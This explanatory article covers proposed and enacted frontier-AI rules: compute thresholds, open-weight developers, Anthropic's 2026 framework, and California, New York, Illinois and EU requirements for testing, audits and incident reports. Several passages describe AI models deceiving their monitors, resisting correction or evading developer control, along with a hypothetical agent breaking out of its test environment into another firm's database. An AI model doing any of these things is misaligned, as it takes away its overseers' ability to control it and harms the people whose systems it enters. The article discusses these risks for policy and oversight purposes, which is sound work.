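# Mandatory Catastrophic-Risk Testing, Outside Evaluation and Disclosure for Frontier AI, and the Dispute over Small and Open Developers

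## What are frontier models, open weights and catastrophic risks?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and the European Union has its own rules. These broadly require the largest developers to plan for severe harms and report serious incidents. Proposals from 2026 would also require testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators, and regular public reports on the remaining danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has campaigned for such rules. Critics say these rules would entrench rich companies and burden small teams and developers who release their models openly.

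### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn input text into output text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons.

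Before training, the weights are random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text and compares its guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) attributes current frontier advances to this later phase.

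Fine-tuning is more training of the same sort, applied to a finished model and usually on a much smaller scale, with a modest set of examples such as a company's own code. It costs far less than building a model from nothing, but it requires access to the weights or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning as a service. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it without anyone's permission, in principle even to remove its refusals. This is why laws treat stolen weights as a serious incident.

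### Why laws count computing power

"Frontier" has no agreed definition. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used the word for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) more precisely defines a frontier system as one whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Both definitions depend on what a model can do, but most laws instead use the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into training it. Even specialists confuse this total with the number of operations per second.

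A common rule of thumb for the first phase of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D the number of tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the line in European law and about an eighth of the 10^26 in most US texts. The later phases add to the total, and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Obernolte introduced, counts them explicitly.

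Regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that someone may have stolen the model by then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, lists three advantages of using training compute instead: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and data centre operators may be able to check it. A compute threshold also keeps the rules narrow, since few companies can afford training runs large enough to reach it.

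Compute thresholds also have well-known weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Training compute also doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model, or for what. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or let the model compute for much longer on each answer. The last happens after training, where no existing threshold applies. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones.

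Counting the covered models is hard. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. All three of the largest date from 2025, so the count probably omits newer ones. Compute works reasonably well as a first screen for which developers deserve a closer look, but it is a poor measure of danger.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

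A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner, and users send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, so that others can study or reproduce the whole process. Few developers do this, so most of what people call open-source AI is open-weight AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition calls for.

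Licences vary too. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

| Developers | Examples | What they release |
|---|---|---|
| Large US companies selling access | Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) | Closed flagships; OpenAI and Google also release some open weights (gpt-oss, Gemma) |
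| Other large US companies | Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Llama, Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron) | Open weights; Nvidia adds much of the training data |
| Chinese laboratories | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) | Open weights |
| Venture-backed start-ups | Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), Arcee AI (Trinity-Large), Mistral (Mistral Large) | Open weights |
| Non-profits | Ai2 (OLMo), EleutherAI (Pythia) | Weights, data and code |
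| Volunteers and public bodies | BigScience (BLOOM), a Swiss public consortium | Weights, data and code |

### Open does not mean small

The table includes both some of the world's richest companies and groups of volunteers. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Open developers are therefore not necessarily small, and a start-up that trains a modest model and sells access to it is small but closed.

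"Small" can mean few parameters, little training compute or little money. These do not always go together, since a wealthy company can train a tiny model for phones and a poor team can fine-tune an enormous one. Legal thresholds mostly use compute and money, so parameter count alone rarely determines whether a law applies.

Still, people have a reason for grouping open and small developers together, because small developers often build on weights that a large company gave away. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at more than 170,000. An earlier Hugging Face survey covered the first seven months of 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), it found that most US open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned,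 compressed or converted for particular chips. Models under 1 billion parameters made up 83% of downloads where the size was known. So a rule that changes what Alibaba or Amazon releases can affect a three-person team that will never train a frontier model. Objecting to this indirect effect is different from saying that the team must itself comply.

Open models are not necessarily far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from when a closed model on public sale reached a given score on a common index to when an open model with that score was released. The gap was 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 days for Ergo. Both would count as frontier models under the one-year definition that Brundage and colleagues use.

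However, an average can hide the fact that an open model matches the frontier in one skill and trails badly in another. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the model scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 75.2 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, Ergo scored 21.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2. Such differences matter when the law is concerned with a few specific dangers.

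### What counts as a catastrophic risk

US texts have largely converged on one definition. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, where that help is not publicly available;
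- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is narrow. It excludes a thousand deaths if each occurs in a separate, unconnected incident. It also excludes a stock-market crash, because the bill does not treat a fall in share values as property damage. Discrimination and disinformation are left out too, although European rules cover violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

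The bill also excludes information that the public can already find in substantially similar form. This is a version of marginal risk, the idea that a model should be judged only on the danger it adds to what existing tools and information already allow. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could defend its model's advice by citing a textbook that gives the same advice, but not by citing a rival's model.

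The 2026 debate centres on four dangers named in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for legislators. The first is biological weapons, since a model might give an untrained person the expert help needed to make or spread a pathogen. The second is offensive cyber operations, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model, which can reportedly already find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems, led the White House in spring 2026 to consider government review of models before release.

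Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and resists correction, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor it. Automated research and development harms nobody by itself, but Anthropic includes it because AI systems that do research could speed up the other three dangers, perhaps faster than safeguards improve. The state bills that CSIS compared cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, but none treats automated research as a separate category.

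### Testing, audit, evaluation and disclosure

People often use "testing" or "auditing" to refer to four separate duties. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer commits to giving each new model a fifty-question quiz on dangerous biology and to adding safeguards if the model scores above 80%.

The developer does its own testing when it gives a model the quiz. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks that the developer did what it promised, such as giving the quiz to every model, recording the scores honestly and adding safeguards when it had said it would. An independent evaluation is an outsider's judgement of how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards suffice. Even if the company fully passed its audit, a virologist might try the model and conclude that the quiz is worthless because it doesn't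 cover fixing failed experiments, which is the hard part of making a pathogen. Disclosure is the duty to tell the public or the government the results. It can take the form of a system card issued with a model, a periodic risk report covering all of a developer's models, or notice of a particular incident.

The FRONTIER Act separates auditing from evaluation. Large developers would hire a third party each year to determine whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks. The very largest would also need an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence, to assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This assessment requires far more judgement than checking records, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

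Anthropic's framework would instead have developers run their own tests and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Because "self-assessment is not enough", an outside evaluator would also form its own view of the risks. Terms vary between proposals, and Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to cover both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems. It is therefore worth checking whether a proposed "audit" would let the auditor conclude that the company's plan is bad, or only that the company followed it.

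### The dispute

The strongest argument for compulsory testing is that the company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also profits from releasing it, while strangers would bear much of the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares such testing to aircraft inspection and wants it to apply to sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The critics' strongest argument is that compulsory testing could concentrate power. Brundage and colleagues concede that outside scrutiny will always cost something, and if only a few rich companies can afford it, a law meant to control a powerful technology could leave that technology in the hands of those companies, including Anthropic. Lambert gives the same fear as a reason people want open models, since they may not trust one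 group to govern AI safely. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and others argued in an open letter of July 2026 that open-weight models support competition and customers' control and should not face additional restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

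## What would Anthropic's 2026 framework require of developers?

Anthropic's fullest account of the rules it wants is its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, a set of recommendations mainly for the US Congress. Some passages read like draft law, while others list options for legislators. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts than others.

Part 1 sets out what developers would have to do. Part 2 asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and repairing the old software that infrastructure depends on. Part 2 proposes much less on loss of control and automated research, where Anthropic considers the work immature.

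### Why transparency no longer seemed enough

Before 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Dario Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework, that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks, as Amodei had seen happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He warns that when requirements are a fixed list, those that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. Disclosure would meanwhile produce evidence for better rules later.

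Amodei now thinks the evidence for new rules has arrived, above all in the Mythos model's ability to find software flaws. But this evidence supports rules on cyberattacks better than rules on the other risks. The essay's claims about those are predictions that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

Another argument for going beyond transparency doesn't depend on what Mythos can do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, points out that California's transparency law, SB 53, has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

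In his essay, Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This goes well beyond President Trump's executive order, which, Quartz reported, calls only for voluntary government access to models before release. Amodei expects the aviation comparison to become outdated. The most powerful systems may later resemble nuclear materials and need harsher rules, but he argues against writing those rules yet.

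The FAA comparison fits the essay better than the framework. The FAA certifies an aircraft design against detailed published standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. The framework contains no such standards for a safe model, and it doesn't clearly require anyone's approval before a developer releases one.

### Before and during training

Larkspur, an imaginary company, earns $2 billion a year from AI and is about to train Larkspur 4, a model that needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, like the worked example in the previous section. This puts the company above the framework's size thresholds, which are 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

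Larkspur must already have a public safety framework and must follow it. At a minimum, the document has to:

- identify the models to which it applies;
- describe how Larkspur evaluates each of the four named risks (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research), including its standards, tests and safeguards;
- name the corporate officer who is primarily accountable for carrying it out;
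- describe how Larkspur can change it.

These requirements mostly cover what the document must discuss, and Larkspur can decide how strict to be. It could adopt the fifty-question biology quiz from the previous section. It could also lower its standards later if it followed its own procedure for changes. Some flexibility is sensible because testing methods go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own voluntary safety framework, went through five versions between February and July 2026. But because of this flexibility, the annual certificate of compliance that Larkspur must send to a government agency is not very informative unless someone has judged the plan itself.

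The company also needs a security programme that covers model weights, the computers that train and run its models, partners' access and its internal development process. The programme must protect against insiders as well as outside attackers. Larkspur describes it publicly in general terms and gives the agency details on request. It must regularly hire or assign people to attack its defences, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far it has fixed them. It must also watch for distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk without permission and uses them to train a copy.

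Larkspur must give staff and contractors an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. It may not retaliate against someone who reports a problem to the authorities in good faith, or forbid such reports in its contracts.

### Testing and release

After training Larkspur 4, the company tests the model for each of the four risks and publishes a summary of the results. Anthropic doesn't prescribe the tests. For biology, Larkspur might compare novices who plan laboratory work with the model's help to novices who have only a search engine. For cyber operations, it might have the model attack a mock company network. To test for loss of control, it might give the model a chance to deceive the software that monitors it. To test for automated research, it might measure how much of its engineers' work the model can do alone.

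Larkspur must publish a system card when it deploys a covered model for general access if, for any of the four risks, the model is materially more capable than anything Larkspur has deployed before or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The card summarises the tests and their results, the model's abilities and limits, its intended and observed behaviour, and any change to Larkspur's earlier public assessment of the risk.

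Suppose Larkspur 4 is much better than Larkspur 3 at finding software flaws, and so needs a card. A smaller, cheaper version sold later with the same safeguards wouldn't need one. If Larkspur then removed that version's filter on biology questions, it might need a card because an old ability would have become easier to misuse. This is a sensible way to avoid paperwork for minor releases, but much depends on the word "materially", which the framework doesn't define. The framework is also inconsistent, because its introduction to the transparency rules calls for a card with every release of a covered model, while the detailed provision calls for one only under the conditions above. The detailed provision applies to "general access", so a release to a few selected customers would apparently not trigger it.

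### The risk report

Larkspur must publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The report describes the ways Larkspur thinks its models could contribute to a catastrophe, explains how their abilities and safeguards affect each one, and estimates how much risk remains.

For biology, the report might consider an untrained person who wants to make a known virus. It might state that Larkspur 4 can correct most of that person's laboratory mistakes, but that filters block such conversations and hired testers got past the filters in only 2 of 500 attempts. The report would then have to use these facts to justify an overall level of risk, not just list test scores.

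Under Anthropic's framework, members of the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning in this argument, and should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they had all of Larkspur's information. Larkspur may redact trade secrets, anything the law requires it to withhold, and anything whose publication would materially compromise public safety, national security or the model's security. It must redact no more than necessary and note what kind of information it has removed.

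These two rules can conflict. The best evidence that a model is dangerous may be the exact question that got past its filters, which no responsible company would publish. The public then has to rely on someone who has read the full version.

### The outside evaluator

Larkspur must begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator receives the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to Larkspur's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

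The evaluator then publishes a review of the latest risk report. The review must address whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, and whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter. It must also say whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially the overall level of each risk. The evaluator may not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as national security matters or the model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise it should generally be free to publish what it likes, including complaints about how Larkspur treated it. For example, it could write that Larkspur's filter tests were too easy and that the remaining biological risk is moderate, not low, but it could not reveal how many parameters Larkspur 4 has.

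This is more than a compliance audit but less than the "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" that Amodei's essay calls for. Under the framework, Larkspur runs the required tests. The evaluator examines the models and forms its own view, but it does not have to repeat the tests.

The timing matters even more. Suppose that Larkspur publishes its risk reports in January and July and releases Larkspur 4 in March. The system card comes out with the model, but the first risk report to cover it appears in July. The evaluator's review comes later still, and the framework sets no deadline for it. If Larkspur's own testing contained a dangerous mistake, customers could be using the model for more than four months before any outside assessment was published.

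Anthropic would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and individual reviewers with major conflicts of interest. But if Larkspur chooses and pays its evaluator, it has a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. An industry fund could pay evaluators, and rules could stop them from quickly taking jobs at companies they have reviewed. Eventually a government agency might do the evaluations itself. Most of these remain suggestions, and Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

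### Reporting incidents

Larkspur must report a critical safety incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that would give it reason to believe that one has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of a covered model's weights, or deliberate and malicious tampering with them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
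- a model's use of deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an engineer discovers on 3 September that someone has copied Larkspur 4's weights, the framework gives the company 15 days, until 18 September, to report it. According to DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, California's law covers stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results, and by then a report would do little to prevent harm. But California is stricter about urgent cases. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives its deadline as 24 hours when an incident poses imminent danger, whereas the framework still allows 15 days, which could give thieves time to use the model before the company reports the theft.

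The agency would share incident reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws. The public might therefore learn of an incident only from a later risk report, if at all.

The definition also has a gap. Suppose a Larkspur agent breaks out of its test environment and gets into another company's database. If it injures no one and doesn't deceive Larkspur about what it did, Larkspur would apparently not have to report the incident, although most people would probably want the government to know.

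### Penalties and the power to block a model

The agency could seek civil penalties if Larkspur failed to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue. Anthropic names no percentage, but at an illustrative 1%, Larkspur would pay $20 million and a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $500 million, so even a very large company could not treat the fine as a minor expense. The framework would also prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, evaluations and disclosures.

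This list doesn't include a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Larkspur would face a penalty if it skipped a promised test and falsely certified that it had run it, but Anthropic's framework states no clear penalty for skipping the test and admitting it, even though it requires developers to follow their plans. A legislature should fix this omission and could do so easily.

Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model. It offers a possible approach in which the agency reviews the published documents and acts if it finds one of four violations:

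1. Larkspur has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

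The agency could then seek a fine for deploying models with inadequate safeguards, or a ban on deploying more covered models until Larkspur corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require Larkspur to restrict the use of models already on the market.

The framework would not require a licence for each model. If Larkspur had a clean record, it could release Larkspur 4 without waiting for the agency. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets the essay as a call for "a prior restraint licensing regime", in which large developers would need permission in advance. This is a fair interpretation of the essay's comparison with the FAA, but the framework's detailed mechanism is weaker. It mostly lets the agency act after a release, or hold back the next model because of a problem with an earlier one.

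Anthropic also lists safeguards against abuse of this power, and legislators could combine them in different ways. One is to make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. For imminent catastrophic risks, courts could hear the case quickly, or the agency could act first but have to reverse the measure if a court did not uphold it within a set period. Anthropic's later draft bill took the court route, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Another safeguard is to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards and let developers challenge remedies through expedited judicial review.

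A third option would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, but it would make the system depend on the evaluator. Suppose Larkspur and its evaluator both call the biological risk low, while the agency's own scientists think the model could help someone start a pandemic. The agency could not seek to block the model on that ground. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. If the evaluator was competent but wrong, the agency would have no remedy. Evaluator shopping is therefore a bigger problem than the framework's short discussion of it suggests.

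Complying with the federal rules would not protect Larkspur from claims under state law. Anthropic also opposes letting federal law override state law, known as preemption, unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as the framework's. Even then, it wants preemption to cover only the specific functions that the federal law takes over.

### What the framework leaves undecided

The framework doesn't name the agency. That choice could matter as much as any of the agency's powers, since a body with few technical staff would struggle to judge a risk report. The framework also doesn't define a "significant" risk. Many people would find a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a pandemic intolerable, but a company might call it low. Catastrophic risk is vaguely defined as "significant death, injury, or damage", although a footnote recommends following California's definition. That definition, which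 Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same numerical thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's.

"Imminent" is also undefined. According to thezvi, the US government had just withdrawn Anthropic's Fable model with 90 minutes' notice by treating it as an imminent risk, even though no such risk existed. Whatever the merits of that decision, an undefined emergency exception could remove much of the protection that court enforcement is meant to provide.

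The list of four risks may also prove too short. The same post calls them a good choice but argues for adding a catch-all category, because nobody knows what future models will make possible. A catch-all would help with the problem Amodei noticed in Anthropic's own policy, but it would also give the agency more discretion, which the framework is meant to limit. Anthropic would instead let the agency review the criteria for covered developers each year, and it expects the list of risks to change. It also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed alongside the training-compute threshold, but does not propose one.

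The framework is weakest on models that a company uses internally, which could steal data, sabotage research or help build a more dangerous successor before any customer sees them. Risk reports must cover substantially riskier internal models, and the security rules apply throughout development, so thezvi's complaint that the framework "entirely" ignores internal development and deployment goes too far. But Larkspur would not have to assess a model before its own engineers started using it, and the framework doesn't make clear whether the agency could restrict that use.

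Anthropic's chief executive has since moved towards the critics on this point. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started developing a model or tried to deploy one internally. Outside auditors would have "employee-like access", and the government would block the development of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under those rules, Larkspur would face its first compulsory assessment before it trained Larkspur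 4, rather than when the model was ready to sell.

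## What do state and European laws already require?

State and European laws already contain much of what Anthropic's framework asks for. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly compliance audit, and the European Union requires developers to test their models. No US state yet requires an independent evaluation, but a provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026 would.

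The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so they would not cover Larkspur 4. If Larkspur trained a successor, Larkspur 5, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the laws would apply. Because the company also earns more than $500 million a year, it would count as a "large frontier developer" and would have to meet all of the laws' requirements.

### The bill that failed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power and, as CSIS notes, auditors. One of its most controversial provisions was a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut down a model completely, along with its copies and modified versions.

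A closed developer can shut down its model by turning off its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Open-source developers therefore feared that the bill would make publishing weights too risky and hold them responsible for what strangers did with a fine-tuned copy. Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but opposition continued. In August 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its creator might switch off.

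The campaign added to the pressure for a veto, although the reason Newsom gave in his message was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included the kill switch.

### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a much lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It is the only one of the three state laws already in force.

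Under SB 53, Larkspur must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases Larkspur 5, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

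According to CSIS, legislators amended the bill in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside reviewer, then removed that requirement before the final vote. The law requires only that a developer disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, so Larkspur could comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them choose their own methods and disclose their evidence, while officials check the claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the Office of Emergency Services. Trusting companies to choose their methods is reasonable while nobody knows which tests work best, but, as ARI objected, SB 53 provides much less for checking their claims. The Carnegie report concludes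 that California needs a stronger evaluation system and better information about serious incidents.

The penalty is also small, and bad publicity would probably worry Larkspur more. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the maximum at $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed a great deal after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but negotiated a replacement text, which became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not require third-party audits, has no whistleblower protections, and sets lower fines than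 the original.

Some accounts of New York's law still mix the original text with its replacement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give the state's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people and add a minimum training cost of $100 million. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, mentions a one-off audit in New York. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the threshold at more than 50 people and has no minimum training cost or audit requirement.

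That text follows California's closely but is stricter in several ways:

- Larkspur must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened, instead of 15 days.
- It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts.
- It must pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the law.
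- A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

The penalties apply when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This closes the gap in Anthropic's proposal, under which Larkspur might escape a fine if it skipped a promised test and admitted it. But it also gives Larkspur a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

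The shorter deadline doesn't help with stolen weights, because New York, and later Illinois, copied California's rule that a theft counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

### Illinois and the compliance audit

Illinois restored the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

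From 2028, Larkspur must hire a third party every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkspur may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but Larkspur can require the auditor's staff to read them on site and take no notes.

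Suppose Larkspur promises in its framework to give every new model a biology quiz, but skips it for one release because its engineers are busy. The auditor would describe the deviation, explain why it happened and recommend a fix. Larkspur would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The law entitles the emergency management agency and the attorney general only to the redacted version, so the state does not automatically learn more than the public does.

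Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer might do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

The industry group TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these were developed for other kinds of work, mostly financial accounts, and provide little guidance on whether a company has adequately tested a model's ability to deceive its monitors. TechNet's point is weaker where a framework contains specific promises, because an auditor can check as a matter of fact whether Larkspur ran a quiz but must use judgment to decide whether it applied "appropriate safeguards".

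OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The General Assembly set the same maximum penalties as New York and extended them to developers that fail to hire an auditor. It also gave employees an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about a complaint. Developers will be able to comply through an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

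### The European Union

European law goes further than any of these states, and it predates them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so both Larkspur 4 and Larkspur 5 would fall under it if the company offered them in Europe. Article 55 requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
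- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that run it from attack.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so testing for severe risks is already compulsory in Europe, although the developer runs the tests. CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluation, which was as controversial in Europe as in the United States.

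The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or it can show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

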